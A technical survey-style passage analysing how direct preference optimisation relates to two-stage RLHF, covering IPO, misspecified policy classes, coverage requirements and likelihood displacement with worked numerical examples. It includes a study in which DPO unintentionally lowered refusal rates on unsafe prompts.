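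The explanation is plausible, but it depends on how long DPO trains. A DPO run that stops at a margin of 2 for a pair of responses gives that pair the same odds as RLHF with a reward gap of 2. In practice, a reward model's gaps are already fixed when the developer chooses β for RL, whereas the margin DPO reaches in training depends on β. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can help DPO. Their experiments don't include a reward model, so they don't test the explanation directly.

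### Identity preference optimisation

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself. The policy then maximises its chance of beating a response from μ, minus the KL penalty. This is still KL-penalised reward maximisation, so the closed form applies with $P(y\succ\mu)$, the average probability that $y$ beats a response from μ, as the reward:

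$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y\succ\mu)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This reward always lies between 0 and 1, so even a unanimous preference has a limited effect. With only two responses, which μ produces equally often, the reward gap is $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the fraction of people who prefer the first. The table gives the factor by which each objective multiplies the reference odds at β = 0.1.

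| Preference for the first response | Factor under RLHF and DPO | Factor under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 1.0 million | 20 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 |
| 100% | Infinite | 148 |

The same β gives a different strength of penalty in each column, because log-odds change about four times as fast as the probability near 50%. But even at β = 0.4, RLHF and DPO would multiply the odds by about 97,000 for a 99% preference.

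IPO can learn from recorded comparisons without estimating $P(y\succ\mu)$. Write ρ for the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, as before. The loss counts each recorded pair once in each order, with a target of 1/β for the winner against the loser and 0 for the reverse. Averaging the two targets gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\rho-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

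So a pair with a single label has a finite target of 5 at β = 0.1. If 80% of the labels favour one response and 20% the other, the minimum is at 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, which is the 80% row of the table. (This is the squared loss $(\beta\rho-1)^2$ from the previous section with a different scale for β.)

Azar and colleagues compared the DPO and IPO losses on small problems with no prompt. In one, the dataset compared each pair of three responses once, and the results ranked them consistently. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy always chose the top-ranked response, for every β they tried. The IPO policy stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. With a uniform reference policy, the policy that exactly minimises the IPO loss gives the responses, from best to worst, probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at β = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at β = 0.1.

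Another test had 1,000 responses that people liked equally and 1,000 random comparisons between them, so the right policy is the uniform reference policy. By chance, about 230 responses will lose every comparison they appear in, and about as many will win every one. DPO put most of its probability on a few winners and gave some losers a probability of around $e^{-57}$, and raising β barely helped. IPO also failed at small β, but approached the uniform policy as β rose.

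Their result with four responses and some cyclic preferences is harder to explain. DPO chose the first response at β = 0.1, while IPO chose the fourth, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. They attribute DPO's choice to the first response's 99% win rate over the second. But if every pair is equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by the sum of their win rates against the others, which is 2.25 for the fourth response and 1.49 for the first. Exact DPO would then choose the fourth response too, so uneven sampling or incomplete training probably contributed to the result.

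IPO doesn't recover the Bradley–Terry version of π*, and its own optimum depends on which responses the dataset contains. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that a response that beats every other one will rank first. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. If a response counts as beating itself half the time, the average win rate under even sampling is 0.53 for A and 0.63 for B, so IPO favours B. A comes first only if C makes up less than a ninth of the samples. DPO also favours B when all pairs are equally common, because these preferences violate Bradley–Terry. When Bradley–Terry holds, IPO always ranks the responses correctly, but sampling can still change how far apart it puts them.

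IPO's advantage is less clear on language models than on these small problems. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods. IPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO.

### Must the optimal policy favour the preferred response?

Yang and colleagues also argue that the equivalence depends on a condition that earlier work had overlooked. They say that π* must give every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. By the closed form, this requires

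$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

The condition fails if the reference policy favours the rejected response too strongly for the reward gap to overcome. In measurements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, it failed for 45.5% of pairs. The paper reporting these measurements concludes that DPO and RLHF optimise "fundamentally different objectives" whenever the condition fails.

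A small example contradicts this. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, 80% of people prefer the first, and the reference policy gives the first a probability of only 10%. At β = 1, π* multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 9 by 4, which gives the first response 31%. The condition fails, because π* still favours the response that most people like less. With labels in their true proportions, the average DPO loss is

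$$-0.8\log\sigma(m)-0.2\log\sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the margin of the first response over the second. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.8, so m = log 4. A policy with this margin also gives the first response 31%, exactly as π* does.

If every label instead favours the first response, the loss is just $-\log\sigma(m)$. It keeps falling as $m$ grows, so DPO pushes the first response towards 100%. This is the divergence that Yang and colleagues describe, but it doesn't depend on their condition:

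| Reference probability of the first response | Their condition | π* for the true reward | DPO with 80/20 labels | DPO with unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fails | 31% | 31% | Approaches 100% |
| 50% | Holds | 80% | 80% | Approaches 100% |

A reward model fitted exactly to the unanimous labels would have an infinite reward gap, so two-stage RLHF would also approach 100%. The divergence is between DPO trained on labels that look certain and RLHF run on the true reward. It disappears when DPO is trained on the true preference probabilities and the policy class is unrestricted.

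In their appendix, they accept that substituting the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry model is valid whichever response π* favours. They say the condition matters because the DPO loss always falls as the preferred response gains probability, but this is true only if nobody ever chooses the other response. Their proof that the condition is necessary has the same flaw. It starts at π*, raises the log-ratio of a preferred response slightly and shows that the loss falls. This step never uses the violated condition, so it would also work for a pair that satisfies it. If people choose the preferred response 80% of the time, this small step away from π* lowers the loss on those labels and raises it on the other 20% by the same total amount.

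The figure of 45.5% mostly reflects how often the reference policy favours the rejected response. In these data, the reward gap divided by β averages only 0.20, while the reference policy's log-ratio between the two responses has a standard deviation of 46.69, so the rewards are too small to change the sign of many log-ratios. Yuan, Yu and colleagues found nearly the same share of pessimistic pairs without using rewards. At β = 0.1, the average reward difference is 0.02. If these were Bradley–Terry rewards, people would choose the preferred response about 50.5% of the time in a typical pair, which is hard to reconcile with treating the labels as certain.

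Yang and colleagues are right that π* can favour a worse response, and a developer may well dislike that. Their alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a term to the objective that rewards favouring the preferred responses. The resulting loss subtracts an extra margin, $\gamma\,(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l))$, from the DPO margin. With whole-response probabilities of around $10^{-60}$, the extra margin would be enormous and every pair would have a weight of 1, so the experiments presumably use some rescaled probability.

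On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's length-adjusted win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. The difference was larger when Yang and colleagues damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. CPO then scored 27.6% and DPO 17.2%, with a newer model as the judge. This is evidence that DPO performs worse with a bad reference policy. But exact two-stage RLHF with the same reference policy and β would have the same starting bias, so the result is a reason to change the objective but doesn't show that DPO fails to optimise the existing one.

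### When the network cannot express the right policy

A real network can't represent every distribution over responses. Changing its parameters to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can make DPO fail even with unlimited labels that follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

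If people choose a response with probability $p$ and the policy's implicit reward predicts $q$, the average DPO loss on that pair is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$. This equals the KL divergence between the two predictions plus the entropy of $p$, which doesn't depend on the policy. DPO therefore solves

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{y,y'}n(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{r^*}(y\succ y')\,\Big\|\,P_r(y\succ y')\Big),$$

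where $r^*$ is the true reward, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards that the network can express and $n(y,y')$ is the number of times a pair appears. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as projecting the true reward onto $\mathcal{R}$. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, the projection finds it whatever the counts are. Otherwise DPO has to compromise, and the common pairs have the most influence on the result.

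Their example has three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

$$e^{\theta},\quad e^{-\theta},\quad 1.$$

The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third. Up to an additive constant, the implicit rewards of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are βθ, −βθ and 0. The rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are therefore always equally far from that of $y_3$, in opposite directions. The true rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both higher than that of $y_3$, so no value of θ can match them.

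Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_3$. The true gap is 1, and DPO matches it by setting βθ = 1. But raising θ also lowers the probability of $y_2$, the best response. At β = 1, $y_2$ falls from 33% to 9%, and the expected reward falls from 2 to 1.85. Other mixtures of pairs lead to very different policies:

| Method and data, at β = 1 | θ | Probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | Expected reward | Reward minus KL |
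|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs $y_1$–$y_3$ | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs $y_1$–$y_2$ | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs $y_2$–$y_3$ | −2.00 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| Two-stage RLHF with the true rewards | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

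DPO moves in the wrong direction when the $y_1$–$y_3$ pairs are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds. At exactly that ratio, it does not move. More labels would not help, because the calculation already uses the true preference probabilities. Poor coverage is not the cause either, since the reference policy produces each of the three responses with probability 1/3.

This mistake can't occur in two-stage RLHF if the rewards are correct. The reference policy is one of the policies being optimised over and has zero divergence from itself, so any policy that achieves a higher objective value than the reference must also have a higher expected reward. The second stage also weights errors by how often the policy produces each response, so the counts in the dataset no longer matter.

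A policy with one parameter is far more limited than a language model, so the example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how common or severe it is in a network with billions of parameters. In the example, RLHF also has a perfect reward model, whereas in practice the reward model is a neural network with limits of its own.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues modify DPO to bring it closer to the two-stage solution. Their method, AuxDPO, starts from an approximation of RLHF that holds when β is large and the policy stays near the reference. The best parameters are then

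$$\theta^*\approx\theta_0+\frac{1}{\beta}F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly changes in the parameters affect the policy. If $F$ has no inverse, a generalised inverse takes its place.

In this formula, θ* depends on the rewards only through the average of reward times gradient, so adding δ(y) to the rewards leaves θ* unchanged if $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta(y)\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ is zero. AuxDPO therefore learns an extra number δ for each response in the dataset, adds $\delta(y_w)-\delta(y_l)$ to the DPO margin and penalises any δ for which this average is not zero. The extra numbers can account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express, so that part doesn't have to distort the policy.

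In the three-response example, the gradients at the reference policy are 1, −1 and 0, so δ must be the same for $y_1$ and $y_2$. Adding δ values of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 to implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 gives 1, 2 and 0, which reproduces every true reward gap. AuxDPO therefore sets βθ = −0.5 whichever pair is compared most often, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses. At β = 1, θ is −0.5, in the right direction but only halfway to the RLHF solution. At β = 10, AuxDPO's θ is −0.050 and the RLHF solution is −0.053. DPO typically uses β near 0.1, so the approximation may be poor in ordinary use.

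The experimental gains are large. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B either on UltraFeedback or on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The comparison includes DPOP, a variant of DPO that discourages lowering the probability of preferred responses.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
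| Before training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was measured as how often the trained model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Training on UltraFeedback raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14.3% of its starting value with DPO and by 32.4% with AuxDPO. Training on RewardBench 2 itself raised it by 56.0% with DPO and 66.7% with AuxDPO. For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy by 8.2%, while AuxDPO raised it by 18.4%.

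It is less clear that AuxDPO works for the reason its theory gives. None of these comparisons includes two-stage RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO comes closer to the RLHF solution. Gopalan and colleagues note that a dataset typically has far fewer pairs than the network has parameters. The gradients for different training responses are then probably linearly independent. If they are, the exact constraint allows only δ = 0, which makes AuxDPO the same as DPO. For large models, they replace the constraint with a penalty on each batch, which allows δ to be nonzero. Part of the gain may come from δ absorbing noisy labels, which would reduce the overfitting described earlier.

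One finding does favour their explanation. When they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which limits the policies the network can express, AuxDPO performed significantly better than DPO. This would follow if AuxDPO corrects for limited networks, but extra freedom in the loss could also explain the gain if it helps more when the network has little freedom of its own.

### Constraints during training

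Limited capacity is only one way in which training departs from the derivation. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) also list early stopping and weight decay, which penalises large parameters. In a follow-up, *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such constraints can obscure DPO's connection to RLHF with an optimal reward.

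DPO and two-stage RLHF can reach different policies because two-stage RLHF applies a constraint to the reward model, while DPO applies it to the policy. For the 80/20 pair at β = 0.1, suppose that training adds a penalty of 0.05 times the square of the fitted quantity. In two-stage RLHF, this reduces the reward gap from 1.39 to 0.90, and the optimal policy then multiplies the reference odds by about 8,000. In DPO, the same penalty on the log-ratio difference ρ puts the minimum at ρ = 0.29, which multiplies the odds by only 1.3. Without the penalty, both methods would multiply the odds by about a million. Real weight decay acts on the parameters, so its effects are less direct, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal in the two methods.

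Kong and colleagues respond by deriving DPO as an estimation problem with Gaussian noise, so that its justification still holds under these constraints. This derivation may better describe what DPO does in practice, but it drops the claim that DPO finds the RLHF policy.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), from the same group, raises a different objection. Suppose the reference policy is ideal for some prompts and poor for others. The paper proves, under mild assumptions, that if DPO, IPO or any of a wide family of similar losses improves the policy on the poor prompts, it must move the policy away from the ideal on the good ones. For example, if 80% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference policy gives that response 80% of the time, the policy already matches people's preferences, but DPO's target at β = 1 raises the response's probability to 94%. Exact two-stage RLHF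 has the same target, so the objection is to the objective that both methods share.

### Which method gains from which limit?

Two-stage RLHF does better in Gopalan and colleagues' example because its reward model can express more than its policy can. If the reward model could express only the policy's implicit rewards, βθ, −βθ and 0, it would fit the same compromise as DPO, and the second stage would produce the same policy. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends Azar and colleagues' proof to restricted policy classes and finds that the two methods still have the same optimal solutions. The argument works when the reward model can express only the policy's implicit rewards.

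DPO can also outperform two-stage RLHF. Suppose the policy is unrestricted but the reward model can express only those rewards. If most comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_3$ but people also label the other pairs, the faulty reward again leads two-stage RLHF to an expected reward of about 1.85 at β = 1. DPO can fit every preference exactly, so it reaches π* and an expected reward of 2.58.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) find that either method can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is more limited. When both have the same limits, online DPO can outperform both two-stage RLHF and ordinary DPO. They also find that two-stage RLHF can need far fewer comparisons than DPO when the true reward depends on only a few features. This advantage comes from learning with limited data, so it can remain even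 when the two methods would reach the same policy with unlimited data.

Gopalan and colleagues point out that one of Shi and colleagues' examples, in which DPO leaves the starting policy unchanged, relies on an unusually symmetric reward. Their own example shows that DPO can also make the policy worse. In practice, a developer rarely knows whether the policy or the reward model is more limited, since both usually start from similar language models.

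## What happens to responses the preference data never compare?

As in the earlier example where the data compared only A and C, a comparison constrains only the ratio of two responses' probabilities. If the data instead compare only A and B, the DPO loss is the same for all of these policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* at β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.32 |
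| Nearly always C | 0.0179 | 0.0292 | 0.9529 | 1.36 |
| Almost never C | 0.372 | 0.608 | 0.020 | 0.27 |

Each policy makes B 1.63 times as likely as A. The loss would be the same whether C were gibberish or the best possible answer.

Like C, nearly all of a language model's possible responses are never compared. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a typical dataset records two per prompt. If the preferred one has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, raising its log-probability by 10 still leaves it at about 10⁻⁵⁶, so nobody will ever see it. DPO therefore changes what users see only through its side effects on other responses. These effects are often good, but the loss does not measure them.

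### How much coverage DPO needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a guarantee for DPO under *global coverage*, which requires that no policy in the class makes any response more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. If the implicit reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference policy, the policy DPO learns falls short of the optimal objective value by at most the order of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

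A counterexample shows that, without global coverage, DPO can fail even when its implicit reward is almost exactly right on the data. There are three possible responses, and the reference policy produces only the first two. Lowering the optimal policy's implicit rewards for those two by 0.01 each doesn't change the margin between them, so the DPO loss stays the same. But at β = 0.1, it multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, which leaves a probability of 9.5% for the third response. Since the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

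A real language model gives no response exactly zero probability. With a reference probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, the third response would add about 12.9 to the divergence. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 1.29 in reward, which is still large for an error of 0.01.

Two-stage RLHF needs only *local coverage*, which limits the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy can gain at most 2R in reward over the reference policy. Its divergence is therefore at most 2R/β, since otherwise the reference policy would score higher on the KL-penalised objective. Local coverage only has to include policies within that bound.

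This separation depends on the reward model's scores being bounded. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail on the same example if the third response's reward could grow without limit, but say that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound.

The local constant isn't small for a language model either. Raising one response's probability from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 0.1% multiplies it by 10⁵⁷ but adds only 0.13 to the KL divergence. The earlier limit from the closed form is more useful. Exact two-stage RLHF can't multiply any response's probability by more than $e^{2R/\beta}$ (about 500 million with R = 1 and β = 0.1), but DPO has no such limit.

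Their remedy is hybrid preference optimisation, or HyPO (unrelated to the HyPO of Yuan, Yu and colleagues). It keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from responses the current policy generates during training. These responses need no labels, so HyPO still needs no reward model.

If the data compare only A and B, a very small penalty of this kind selects the policy with the lowest KL divergence among those that fit the data. That policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.296, 0.483 and 0.220. C stays close to its reference probability of 0.2, far below the 0.529 it has under π*. The penalty rules out extreme policies but can't supply the missing information about C.

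On Reddit summaries, HyPO improved both measures that the theory concerns:

| Pythia model | Method | GPT-4 win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. On the summaries, HyPO's win rate was still lower than those published for PPO, so controlling the divergence probably accounts for only part of reinforcement learning's advantage.

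### Perfect scores for useless policies

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider the case where each response appears in only one pair, with one label. If every response has its own parameter, any policy that gives all the rejected responses zero probability and all the preferred ones more than zero reaches the lowest possible loss. The preferred responses could each have a probability of 10⁻¹², with the remaining probability on text that appears nowhere in the data. According to Fisch and colleagues, β can limit how fast training approaches a degenerate policy but does not change the end result.

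This shows that bad policies can minimise the loss, but not that training reaches them. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent on a single pair would always make the preferred response more likely, because its score would rise, the rejected response's score would fall by the same amount, and the other scores wouldn't change. With one pair, the preferred response can therefore become less likely only if responses share parameters.

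### Likelihood displacement

Preferred responses often do become less likely during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*: the loss falls, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The pair from the worked example could go through these stages at β = 0.1:

| Stage | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss |
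|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Later | −43 | −46 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Later still | −45 | −55 | 1.2 | 0.263 |

By the last row, the preferred response is 20 times less likely than at the start, but the rejected one is about 3.3 million times less likely, so the loss has fallen.

This can happen in the bag-of-words model that Fisch and colleagues analyse, a very simple language model that gives each word one score and ignores word order. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely before training, and it is trained to prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". The two sentences differ in only one word, so training raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog".

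| Change in the scores of "cat" and "dog" | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| +1 and −1 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 15.3% |
| +2 and −2 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 46.7% |

The preferred sentence gains probability at first, then loses it to repetitions of the word that distinguishes it from the rejected one. An upper bound on the preferred sentence's probability provably falls throughout training, and falls more steeply when the two responses are similar. A real network uses context, which should make such repetition less common.

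*ACPO* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in a model that handles images and text. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose briefly, then fell to about +2, while the implicit reward of the rejected responses fell to about −25. The paper presents this as likelihood displacement, but a positive implicit reward means the preferred responses were still more likely than under the reference policy.

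### When displacement is harmless

Lowering the probability of both responses in a pair is sometimes correct. In the three-response example, people prefer B to A, yet π* lowers B's probability from 0.300 to 0.292 because C is better than both. Something similar happens whenever the best responses are missing from the data.

Song and colleagues argue that shared features let DPO find such responses. In one version of their example, three responses start out equally likely and have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), with rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. The data compare only the first two. The policy's scores are linear in the features, so learning that the second beats the first by 4.5 implies that the third beats the second by 4.5 as well. At β = 5, the probabilities become 10.5%, 25.9% and 63.6%. The preferred response has fallen from 33%, and the best one has gained although nobody ever compared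 it. (The paper assigns the rewards in the opposite order, which would make the unseen response the worst and its probability fall.)

One simulation used 100 responses, 50 of which appeared in the preference data. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while the preferred responses became less likely. When the responses shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality.

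Some decline is also unavoidable. The log-ratio of any other policy, averaged over responses from the reference policy, is minus a KL divergence, and so negative. *From r to Q* used this to explain displacement, assuming that the preferred responses are typical of the reference policy, as they might be after supervised fine-tuning on them. Song and colleagues consider it more realistic that both responses in a pair come from the reference policy. The calculation then implies that the two log-ratios must fall on average, but not that the preferred one must.

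### How training for refusals reduced refusals

Displacement does harm when the probability goes to worse responses. Razin and colleagues produced this in a simple setting with one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained.

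In their explanation, a network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each token by multiplying that embedding by the token's own vector. Training the network to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with saying no.

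Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1.5, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (−0.5, −1). Moving the embedding by three times this difference changes the scores by −1.5, −5.25 and +1.5. If the starting probabilities are 85%, 5% and 10%, they become 29.7%, 0.04% and 70.2%. The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 17 to about 720, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

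For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle\sum_k h^{w}_k,\;\sum_k h^{l}_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^{w}_k\Big\|^2.$$

Here $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred and the rejected response. The brackets denote an inner product, which is large when the two sums are long and point in similar directions. A higher score predicts more displacement. The theory treats the embeddings as freely trainable, which they aren't in a real network, so the prediction needed testing.

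In one experiment, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen by CHES score. The higher a group's scores, the more probability the preferred responses lost during training, while in the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. The edit distance between the two responses, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, barely predicted these changes.

The safety experiment used prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Two models that had already been through alignment training wrote two responses to each prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and a general reward model chose between them. DPO then had this effect on the training prompts:

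| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Results were also similar when ties were broken at random rather than by the general reward model, which might favour the more compliant of two refusals. Refusals fell whether training used only pairs of two refusals or only pairs of two non-refusals.

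This result is striking because the training's only goal was refusal, but the preference pairs in this setting were very similar. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement there is often harmless. It may do more harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several reports of DPO making reasoning worse, and points out that only a few responses to a mathematics problem are correct.

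### Where the lost probability goes

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a different account, called the squeezing effect. When training lowers one token's probability, the gradient also raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so the most likely token gains probability and nearly all the others lose it.

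The table shows one large gradient step (with a learning rate of 2) applied directly to the scores of four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down the fourth | After pushing down the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Second | 10% | 2.9% | 15.7% |
| Third | 9% | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| Fourth | 1% | 0.03% | 1.3% |

Pushing down the fourth token, which had a probability of only 1%, lowered the second token's probability by seven percentage points. Pushing down the most likely token instead raises the probability of all the others. Ren and Sutherland conclude that DPO does more damage when the model would hardly ever write the rejected responses, and that this partly explains why DPO works better on the model's own responses.

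DPO also applies an upward push to the preferred response. At the first token where the two responses differ, both pushes act on the same probabilities, and the squeezing terms cancel. After that token the contexts differ, so the later tokens of the rejected response directly receive only the downward push. The full effect in a network is harder to predict, as Ren and Sutherland acknowledge.

They tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the preferred responses, the rejected ones and rephrased versions of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred responses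 only from −130 to −90. So DPO had mostly strengthened what the model already favoured, which may be why some models start repeating phrases.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the same effect to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, where the downward push makes errors grow fastest. It proposes using an existing training method that favours flatter regions of the loss.

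### Keeping the preferred responses likely

The simplest remedy adds a supervised term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

The coefficient α sets how strongly training imitates the preferred responses. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusals.

DPO-Positive (DPOP), compared with AuxDPO earlier, adds a penalty only when a preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference policy. The penalty reduces the margin by λβ times the fall in log-probability. In the last row of the displaced pair, the fall is 3, so with λ = 5 and β = 0.1 the margin drops from 1.2 to −0.3. The loss rises from 0.263 to 0.854, so displacement no longer lowers it. A model can still avoid the penalty by copying the recorded wording while its other answers get worse.

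Filtering removes the pairs that cause displacement. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length because longer rejected responses tend to score higher. This raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is wasteful if the labels are expensive. DPO also caused no displacement on refusals and non-refusals from a varied set of models, so collecting pairs whose responses differ more may be better.

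Ren and Sutherland suggest fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer improbable, so pushing them down causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained with the usual procedure, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) says the method makes the rejected responses more "on-policy", meaning closer to what the model itself would write.

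*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives a loss that resists displacement without an extra penalty term, so there is no additional coefficient to tune.

Some of the downward push is probably worth keeping. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that the push works against the model's eventual improvement early in training, but later helps the model on unfamiliar data. The paper suggests that this may be part of why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

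### How well implicit rewards rank new responses

Displacement is also a failure of the implicit reward. The ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's averages 1 over responses sampled from the reference policy. If a preferred response has a ratio below 1, some other response must have a ratio above 1, and the implicit reward ranks that response above the preferred one. In the example with "No" and "Never", the implicit reward orders the training pair correctly but ranks "Yes" above both.

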